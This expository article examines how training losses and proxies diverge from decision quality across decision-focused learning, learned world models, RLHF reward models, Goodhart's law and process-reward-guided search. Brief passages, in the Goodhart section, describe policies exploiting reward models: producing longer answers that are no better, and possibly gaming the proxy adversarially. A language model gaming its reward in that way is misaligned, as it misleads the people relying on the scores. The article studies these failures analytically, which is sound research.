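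The general rates depend on α, the exponent that describes how rare near-ties between decisions are. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret are:

| α | Predicting first | Minimising regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit on near-ties) | 1/n^0.5 | 1/n^0.5 |
| 1 (costs spread smoothly across the boundary) | 1/n | 1/n^0.67 |
| 2 (near-ties rarer) | 1/n^1.5 | 1/n^0.75 |

These rates require a correct model, and the faster rates for predicting first also require its predictions to be accurate for nearly every case, not only on average. Hu and colleagues show that no method can improve on the slower rates in the worst case if it assumes only that the family contains the best decision rule.

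They also compared least squares with SPO+ in a shortest-path experiment with up to 1,000 training cases, using SPO+ because minimising regret directly was infeasible. Least squares was better with a correct model, and SPO+ was better with a linear model that was too simple. With a flexible kernel model, least squares did almost as well as with the correct model, and SPO+ had higher regret. Part of that gap may be due to the training procedure, because SPO+ with the kernel model was so slow that they switched to an approximate method above 500 cases.

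This result weakens the argument from misspecification, since a firm that can use a flexible model may not need to train on the decision. But random forests are also flexible, and they did poorly in the earlier experiment with the same amount of data, so a flexible model helps only if it suits the problem.

### Choosing which data to collect

When data are hard to obtain, knowledge of the task can also guide which cases to measure. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, keep a set of candidate models and favour the cases where the models' predicted cost vectors differ most in direction. For two roads, predicted costs of (1, 2) and (10, 20) lead to the same choice because they have the same direction, even though they are far apart. Moving from (1, 1.1) to (1.1, 1) is a much smaller change, but it reverses the choice.

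This measure requires no solver. It isn't perfect, since (1, 2) and (1, 10) point in different directions but lead to the same choice. In tests on diagnosing heart disease and assigning jobs to language models, the method reached the same decision quality with much less data than methods that ignored the decision. Its advantage has been proven only when there is a clear gap in decision quality between the best models and the rest.

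### When the task changes

An accurate forecast of travel times can serve any route, while a model trained on the decision learns what matters for its own task. The PEAR paper tests this by training models on routes from the top left to the bottom right of the grid and then using them for routes from the bottom left to the top right. The table shows regret in percent:

| Degree | Routes | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
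|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same as in training | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | New | 0.14 | 9.38 | 0.32 |
| 8 | Same as in training | 15.43 | 4.40 | 4.25 |
| 8 | New | 14.00 | 43.40 | 21.42 |

The new routes make no real difference to the models trained with squared error, but regret with SPO+ rises about tenfold at degree 8. The paper suggests that the decision-focused methods memorise good paths instead of learning costs that transfer to new routes.

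Some changes to the constraints favour PEAR over squared error. When the weight limit of the degree-8 knapsack falls from 50% of the total weight to 30%, regret is 4.3% with squared error, 2.0% with SPO+ and 1.6% with PEAR. When the limit rises to 90%, PEAR is still best at 1.2%, but SPO+ is worse than squared error (3.1% against 2.7%). On the portfolio problem, squared error does best once the investor can also sell short. According to the paper's abstract, PEAR's gains persist when constraints change, but its gains over squared error persist only on the knapsack.

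A forecast is also useful to people. Hu and colleagues note that most decision tools support a human planner, who can check a predicted travel time against experience or ask what would happen under different constraints. The planner can't do either with a predicted cost of −1.4. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest using a weighted mix of regret and squared error to avoid such predictions.

### The cost of calling a solver

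Squared error works with any standard regression software, and it trains faster because it doesn't need a solver. In the shortest-path benchmark, training took 6 to 9 seconds with squared error, 24 to 38 with PEAR and 42 to 49 with SPO+. The difference is unimportant for a problem this small, but it can determine which loss to use when each problem takes minutes to solve.

Some methods also need the optimal decision for every training case, which takes a lot of computation for large problems. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) avoids this by testing small changes to the model's parameters. For each change, it solves the problem with the new predictions and records the true cost of the resulting decision. It then moves the parameters towards the changes with the lowest costs. It doesn't need the optimal costs, because minimising task loss also minimises regret.

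The method needs no slopes, and it can handle predictions that enter the constraints by adding the cost of repairing an infeasible decision. But it learns nothing from an update in which none of the changes alters a decision, and it calls the solver more often. With 20 search directions, one step each way and 32 training cases at a time, each update needs 20 × 2 × 32 = 1,280 solver calls. SPO+ would need 32, plus one call per case in advance to find the optimal decision.

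Another approach replaces the solver with a neural network. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) first train a network to turn the parameters of a routing problem into a good route, without any solved examples. They then freeze this network and train the predictor through it. The network outputs a degree of selection between 0 and 1 for each road, so its output changes smoothly with the predictions and provides a slope for training the predictor.

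They tested this on two routing problems that are hard to solve exactly. One is the travelling salesperson problem with costs that depend on direction, and the other is collecting as much reward as possible within a travel budget. The method consistently led to better decisions than predicting first, and it trained faster than the other decision-focused methods, even including the time to train the network. However, Liu warns that a learned solver's errors become part of the training loss, so the predictor may adapt to the network's mistakes.

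## Does the mismatch also arise with learned world models and reward models?

The mismatch arises with both. The planners in earlier sections had the rules of their problems built in, so a program solving a Rubik's Cube could calculate exactly which state a move would lead to. A robot usually has to learn the rules from experience. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program fits a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then plans with it.

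Researchers usually fit world models by maximum likelihood. If the model predicts a normal distribution with fixed variance, this is the same as minimising squared error. But the task loss depends on the reward the program collects when it acts on its plans.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 world models for cartpole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and 2,400 for the HalfCheetah running robot. They then compared each model's likelihood with the average reward a planner earned over ten trials when it used that model to choose actions.

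Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to lead to more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole range of states. This makes sense because a good controller visits only a small part of that range, and model errors elsewhere don't affect it.

They also attacked one cartpole model that achieved a reward of 176, out of a maximum of about 180. They searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. A model with slightly better likelihood can therefore achieve little more than half the reward. The attack doesn't measure how often such changes occur in ordinary training, which doesn't include this search.

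Likelihood does have a theoretical justification, known as the simulation lemma. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that limits the difference between a policy's total reward in the model and in reality. The part of the limit that comes from model error is

√2 γR/(1 − γ)² × √ε

where R is the largest possible reward per step and ε measures the model's average error on the training data (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). With γ = 0.99 and no negative rewards, the total can never exceed 100R. The limit falls below that only if ε is less than about 0.00005. Like the bound on greedy policies, it rules out very little unless the model is almost perfect. A second term grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, which is what usually happens when a policy improves.

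### Weighting errors by their effect on value

One remedy is to give more weight to errors that affect task performance. Lambert and colleagues weighted each training case by its closeness to the optimal trajectory, which helped cartpole models learn from small datasets. But this requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose solutions and found that the most common approach is to judge a predicted state by its value. For a recorded next state s′, the loss is

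(V(s′) − average of V over the model's predicted next states)²

If a robot's camera sees patterned wallpaper, errors in predicting the pattern add nothing to this loss, because the pattern doesn't change the value. The true value function V is unknown, so the original version of the loss uses the worst case over a set of possible value functions, and later versions use the current estimate of V. The game-playing system MuZero uses a related loss.

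This loss can itself be a poor surrogate, as Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. The problem occurs when the model makes random predictions and training compares one sampled prediction with one recorded state. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the model can also predict a state worth 4:

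| Model | Average value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 5 | 50 |
| Always predicts the state worth 4 | 4 | 26 |

Training would choose the model that always predicts 4, even though that model's average value is wrong and the true probabilities were available. The expected loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, so it penalises a model for being random even when the world is random. The loss is therefore not consistent in the sense used earlier for regret.

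Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two predictions, estimating their variance and subtracting it. Most systems of this kind use deterministic models, which always make the same prediction for the same state and action and so don't have the problem. In experiments, stochastic models performed better in some environments.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Another approach is to train the world model and the policy on the same objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) do this in *Mismatched No More*, using a lower bound on the expected reward. For a whole trajectory with total reward R, the idea is

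log(average of R in reality) ≥ average in the model of [log R + log(p/q)]

where p is the trajectory's true probability and q is its probability under the model. The term log(p/q) penalises the policy for relying on events that are more likely in the model than in reality. The true probabilities are unknown, so a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones estimates the ratio. The guarantee holds only if that classifier is as good as possible.

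The most accurate model does not maximise this bound. Suppose two trajectories are equally likely and have total rewards of 1 and 3, so the true average is 2. With an accurate model, the bound is (log 1 + log 3)/2 = 0.55. A model that gives the better trajectory a probability of 3/4 overestimates the average reward, but the penalty cancels the overestimate, and the bound is log 2 = 0.69, exactly the log of the true average.

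Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that optimistic models can speed up exploration. Their practical method, which departs from the theory in some ways, generally performed about as well as earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

Total prediction error can be a poor guide to planning success. For a controlled experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), Wang, Fan and Huang built a gridworld where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state, but only six affect the decision. Across 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers. Two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but one succeeded 97% of the time and the other 37%.

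The design partly guarantees this result, because the planner looks up the exact value of each predicted state from the relevant numbers alone. In practice, people rarely know which numbers are relevant, and an attempt to estimate their relevance from a learned model failed. Relevance also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour determined which goal was safe, the ranking of the models reversed.

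Many recent world models learn from images. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the list for the next image. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted encoding is closest to that of a goal image. Because the encoding is itself learned, prediction error can be low simply because all images have nearly the same encoding, in which case the planner can't tell them apart. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that removing a loss term that keeps the encodings spread out reduced prediction error by a factor of about 10,000, while planning success fell on every task.

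Healthy models show a milder version of the mismatch. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) continued training each of six models in three ways, giving 18 configurations. To separate the model's effect from the search's, they had every model choose from the same 128 candidate plans and ran all the candidates in a simulator. Prediction error fell in all 18 configurations, but choices on the development data improved significantly in only seven.

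Error fell by 23% in two of the configurations. The model for pushing a T-shaped block closed 57% of the gap between its original choices and those made with the true outcomes, while the model for moving a cube closed only 8%.

The reason is that a planner only compares candidates. If the true costs of three plans are 1, 2 and 3 and the model predicts 11, 12 and 13, the choice is still right. Lu and colleagues therefore measure the error that remains after the best possible rescaling and shift of the predicted costs. Let u be this remaining error for each plan:

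u = aĉ + b − c, with a > 0

The chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, and rescaling and shifting the predictions doesn't change which plan that is. Its true cost can exceed the best plan's by at most the difference between their u values, so the regret is at most twice the largest absolute value of u. Across 18 configurations from six starting models, the reduction in the average remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for ordinary prediction error. Ordinary error was therefore still informative, and the size of the difference is uncertain because the sample is small.

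An error shared by all the predicted outcomes can still lead the planner to pick the wrong plan. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two plans end at 1 and −2. If the model places every outcome 2 too far to the right, it predicts 3 and 0, and the planner picks the second plan even though the first ends closer to the goal. Min and colleagues found that the shared error was the larger part of the total error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the predicted differences between plans led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. But in a separate test with another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks.

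Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested a model as they continued training it on the block-pushing task. The first pass through the data cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, error fell by another 11% while success stayed flat. On a navigation task, a 93% cut in error brought no detectable improvement. Each evaluation used only 50 test problems, too few to detect differences smaller than about four to seven points, so small gains may have been missed.

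In some cases, performance falls as prediction improves. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, reward could rise and then collapse while prediction error kept falling. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a reproduction of a published model in which choosing by one-step error would have selected the worst of three versions for long plans.

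The mismatch also affects world models that a language model writes as computer code. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes programs that simulate a game and pass a check against sampled moves but get a rare rule wrong. If a rule applies to one move in 10,000, a check of 1,000 random moves will miss it about 90% of the time, even though it may decide the game.

So far, retraining visual world models has not reliably fixed the mismatch. Min and colleagues tested several training objectives in 72 runs. Some improved the predicted differences between plans, but none produced a confirmed gain in planning success over ordinary training with the same budget. Lu and colleagues instead put the predicted costs from three separately trained models on the same scale, averaged them and added a penalty for disagreement. This raised success on the block-pushing task from 89.6% to 92.0%,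 compared with 89.3% for a single model given the same planning compute.

### Reward models already learn to rank

A reward model scores the outputs of a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns to give the chosen output a higher score than the rejected one. Its usual loss is

log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

This is the logistic function that Chrestien and colleagues use to rank states for search. The language model, called the policy, then trains on the scores with a policy gradient method. It generates outputs for a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those below average less likely.

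Researchers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they order correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow.

For example, suppose the policy produces each of three outputs a third of the time:

| Output | True reward | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
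|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The narrow model has perfect accuracy, while the wide model puts B and C in the wrong order. But the narrow model's rewards are all close to their average, so each update barely changes the policy. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each output, the true reward initially rises 45 times as fast with the wide model.

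### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance. For a given prompt, it is the variance of the reward over outputs sampled from the policy:

reward variance = average of (r(output) − average r)²

In the example, it is about 0.00007 for the narrow model and 0.20 for the wide one.

Multiplying the narrow model's rewards by 50 would solve the problem in this case. It wouldn't help if a model's rewards already covered the full range but were nearly the same for every output the policy is likely to produce. To rule out differences of scale, the experiments first put all reward models on a common scale.

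Their main theorem concerns the time that the average reward takes to rise by a fixed amount. This time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times lower makes the minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as the reward used in training. Low variance makes the slope of the objective small, and the proof shows that the slope can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. The theorem assumes very small training steps and exact slopes, while real training estimates the slopes from samples.

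A further theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high reward to one good output and the same low reward to everything else. It works well for a policy that sometimes produces that output, but it gives almost no guidance to one that almost never does.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory using the language model Pythia-2.8B as the policy and a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from a public dataset. They also built a sixth, with perfect accuracy and low variance, by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order.

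| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the low-variance model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, that advantage disappeared, and the true reward could eventually fall because of over-optimisation.

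After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial low-variance model. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rise together, so it's impossible to tell from those five which matters more. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

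Other experiments used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with several language models of up to about 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the language model. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model, but it was inaccurate, so the large increase in its own reward didn't carry over to the true reward.

Reward variance can also guide the choice of prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that a prompt's reward variance sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on it, and favours high-variance prompts.

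### When order is enough

Accuracy is enough for some uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N outputs and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. In the example with three outputs, the narrow model would always choose correctly, while the wide model would pick the worse output when choosing between B and C.

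*RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), provides evidence on both uses. It mainly measures how often a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

The benchmark was much less informative about training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with a policy gradient method. Low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but the language model performed about equally well when trained with reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark.

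Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even closely related ones such as a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and a Tulu policy, which both descend from the same original Llama model. It also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. These results fit the theorem that the best reward model depends on the policy, although differences in variance are only one possible explanation. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model.

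*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also finds that accuracy on *RewardBench 2* prompts predicts training results much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training. Plain accuracy predicted the results less well than measures that account for how harmful each ranking error is.

The right surrogate therefore depends on what uses the estimate:

| Use of the estimate | What affects the result | Change with no effect |
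|---|---|---|
| GBFS or best-of-N sampling | Order of the scores | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| A* | Differences in h compared with differences in g | Adding a constant to every h |
| Shortest-path solver | Relative sizes of the costs | Multiplying every cost by the same positive number |
| Policy gradient | Gaps between the rewards of likely outputs | Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt |

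One part of *RewardBench 2* does test the spacing between rewards, using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives 5 to red, 1 to green and 0 to brown. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is four times the gap between green and brown. Training on these rewards would mostly teach the language model to say red. The benchmark therefore also checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

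## Is this mismatch a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law covers part of the mismatch. Some failures of learned estimators get worse the harder a decision rule searches for the best-scoring option, and the law describes these well. Others, such as ties, occur even when the estimator is exact, so the law doesn't cover them.

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four variants, called regressional, extremal,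 causal and adversarial.

### Sorting the failures

Goodhart effects can arise at the two points where these systems optimise a proxy. Training minimises a surrogate loss instead of the task loss, and the decision rule then optimises the estimator's output instead of the true value.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy equals the goal plus noise, because selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. A shortest-path solver has this problem with predicted travel times, because the route with the lowest predicted total is likely to be one whose travel time the model underestimates.

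In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. Learned heuristics fail in this way at states that were not included in the training loss, because GBFS expands the states with the lowest scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

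Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. A model of wind speeds can be accurate until someone uses it to site so many windmills that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training on it produces longer answers that are no better. The world models with collapsed encodings are another example. Their training lowered prediction error by making all images look alike to the planner, which did not improve planning.

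The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. A travel-time model or a puzzle heuristic has no goals, so this variant hardly arises in route planning or puzzle search. It could arise when a language model is trained against a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argued in 2022 that the models in its experiments were not capable enough for this, but noted that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

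Several failures occur without optimisation pressure and without any collapse in the relationship between proxy and goal. A\* can expand thousands of unnecessary states even when its heuristic is the exact cost-to-goal, because the tied states are equally good. The shop that orders the average demand pays 25% too much even if its forecast of the average is perfect. A reward model with low variance can rank every output correctly, yet the policy trained on it can still improve slowly.

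### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The regressional effect can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose N options all have the same true value, and an estimator scores each one with independent Gaussian noise that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top score is below x only if all N scores are below x, which has a probability of Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single score. Differentiating gives the density of the top score, and its average is

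average overrating = ∫ x × N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the density of the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives this derivation. The average top score has no simple formula for most N, but *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) computes the gap between the highest and lowest scores numerically, and half of that gap is the overrating. For larger N, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) offer the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

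| Options | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The overrating grows slowly with the number of options, N, because large Gaussian errors are rare. It is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, and going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6.

When the forecasts are of costs and the firm picks the lowest, the chosen forecast tends to be too low rather than too high. If ten routes all take 60 minutes and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the chosen route's forecast averages 60 − 1.54 × 5 = 52.3 minutes. The lorry therefore arrives on average almost eight minutes later than the firm expects, even though the forecasts for each route are right on average.

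Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name and showed that it doesn't depend on the options being equal or the noise being Gaussian. Let v be the true values and v̂ the estimates, with each estimate correct on average. If i is the chosen option and j is the best one, then

v̂(i) − v(i) ≥ v̂(i) − v(j) ≥ v̂(j) − v(j)

The first step holds because no option is better than j, and the second because no estimate is higher than v̂(i). The last expression averages zero, so the first averages zero or more.

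Overrating is different from regret. In the ten-route example, the firm has no regret because every route takes 60 minutes. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate what happens with three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates again have a standard deviation of 1. The paper corrects an error in the original simulation that had made the overrating look much smaller.

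| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overrating of the choice | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Overrating is greatest when the gap is 0, where regret is impossible. With a gap of 1, overrating is lower, but 27% of choices are wrong and each has a regret of at least 1, so average regret is at least 0.27. So a firm whose plans always cost more than forecast can't conclude from this that it is choosing badly.

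Picking the option with the highest estimate causes less overestimation when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, and it exceeds the true value by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero.

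Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and pull it towards what one expected beforehand. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), with w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat for this reason, while Manheim and Garrabrant write that it cannot be avoided. Both can be true because the adjustment makes the winner's estimate right on average but doesn't remove the noise that causes wrong choices. If all the options have the same prior and the same amount of noise, the adjustment doesn't change their order.

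Shrinking estimates toward the prior mean can change their order when some are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with a noise variance of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8 and becomes the better choice. This could matter for search, since a heuristic is usually less reliable at states unlike its training data. As Ben-Haim notes, the difficulty is knowing where to get the probability distributions.

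### When more optimisation is useless or harmful

Choices don't necessarily get worse as the score overstates the chosen option's value by more. With Gaussian noise, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options is usually better than the highest-scoring of ten, though not as good as its score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when this stops being true. They write the proxy M as the goal G plus an error ξ and keep only the options whose M is above a threshold m, so raising m represents stronger optimisation. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. Which one applies depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution.

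Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds x with a probability of e^(−10x), which gives it an average of 0.1. If the threshold m is above 1, an option with true value g passes with a probability of

e^(−10(m − g)) = e^(−10m) × e^(10g)

The threshold appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every option. Raising the threshold rejects more options but doesn't change the mix of those that pass, so their average true value stays at 0.90.

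Now suppose the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds x with a probability of (0.1/x)³. This is a power law, under which very large errors are much more common. For thresholds of 1.1 or more, an option passes with a probability proportional to 1/(m − g)³, and integrating over g gives

average true value of the survivors = m/(2m − 1)

This is 0.92 at m = 1.1 and falls towards 0.5, the average of all the options, as the threshold rises. The two kinds of error have similar standard deviations (0.10 and 0.087), and moderate selection works about equally well with both:

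| Share of options kept | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.18% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.04% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.001% | 0.90 | 0.56 |

With the exponential error, the best option is always e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely to pass as the worst. With the power law, this ratio is (m/(m − 1))³, which is only 1.4 at m = 10. At that point, almost every option that passes does so because of an enormous error, and a bad option is nearly as likely to have such an error as a good one.

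In this example, over-optimisation is never worse than choosing at random. It can be worse if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a thicker tail for worse options. Strong enough selection then picks the worst options, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

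Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this coupling further. If goal and error are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among the survivors is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for high thresholds. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and no covariance, the goal rises by 0.8 for every unit of the proxy. They call this case benign, because the goal keeps rising even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the survivors shrinks to zero. In the Gaussian case the average goal is a straight-line function of the proxy, so a proxy that is useful at first remains useful at any level of selection.

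In the other example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero. Among cases that pass a threshold m, the average goal falls roughly as 1/m^(b − 1), where a larger b now means a thinner tail. At a threshold of 100, the average is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4. The thinner tail gives the worse result here, so the rule that heavy tails are worse holds only when error and goal are independent.

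A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a measure can correlate well with the true goal and still select a poor option. They sampled 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The scores correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version that scored highest had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539.

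These results mean that a learned heuristic's rare, extreme errors matter more than its average error. As with the world models' candidate plans, regret is at most twice the largest error, however many options there are. But a longer search is more likely to reach the few states where the heuristic's estimate is far too low.

### Search guided by process reward models

Researchers can test these ideas in search using language models that solve mathematics problems. A process reward model (PRM) scores a partial solution (the problem plus the reasoning steps so far) by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The PRM serves as a heuristic, except that higher scores are better. The language model proposes several next steps, and the search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores.

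Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a lower limit on how often such a search picks a dead end, a partial solution that can no longer lead to the right answer. They assume that each score is the true value plus a bounded bias plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the candidates include n good partial solutions and k dead ends, and let Γ be the largest lead that any good one has over any dead end before noise. Then for any number λ,

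P(top score is a dead end) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^n × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^k]

The first factor is the probability that every good candidate has noise of at most λ. The second is the probability that at least one dead end has noise above Γ + λ. When both happen, that dead end overcomes even the largest lead and comes first. λ can be any number, so we can choose the value that gives the highest lower bound.

The table shows this limit when every good candidate leads every dead end by exactly one standard deviation of the noise, along with the actual probability:

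| Good candidates | Dead ends | Lower limit | Actual probability of picking a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 35% | 61% |
| 1 | 63 | 72% | 89% |
| 8 | 56 | 20% | 43% |

The search gets worse when only dead ends are added, but it makes fewer mistakes when there are eight times as many good steps and dead ends alike. The danger is therefore greatest when the language model rarely proposes a good step. Joo and Klabjan make a similar point about weak language models, which give the PRM few good candidates and many chances to overrate a bad one.

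Mistakes also accumulate over the steps. If the search keeps only one partial solution and has at least a 5% chance of picking a dead end at each step, its chance of surviving 20 steps is at most 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Unlike GBFS, it can't return to a state it passed over, because it has discarded the alternatives. Keeping w partial solutions helps, because at least w dead ends must outrank every good candidate to eliminate them all. The paper's abstract suggests that dead ends become more likely to get high scores at greater depth, but the proof shows only that the total risk builds up, and in the paper's model the noise shrinks or stays the same with depth.

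The definition of a dead end is also idealised. A language model can detect a mistake and start again, so a partial solution with a wrong step may still lead to the right answer. In practice, most dead ends are probably partial solutions that rarely lead to a correct answer.

### A more robust selection rule

Joo and Klabjan propose a different way to choose which m partial solutions to keep. Let s be the list of scores, let q have a 1 for each candidate kept and a 0 for the rest, and let K list how similar each pair of candidates is, from 0 to 1. The rule is to maximise

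s·q − B√(qᵀKq)

The second term is the largest total error the chosen set could have, assuming similar candidates have similar errors. B sets the size of those errors. So the rule picks the set with the best guaranteed total.

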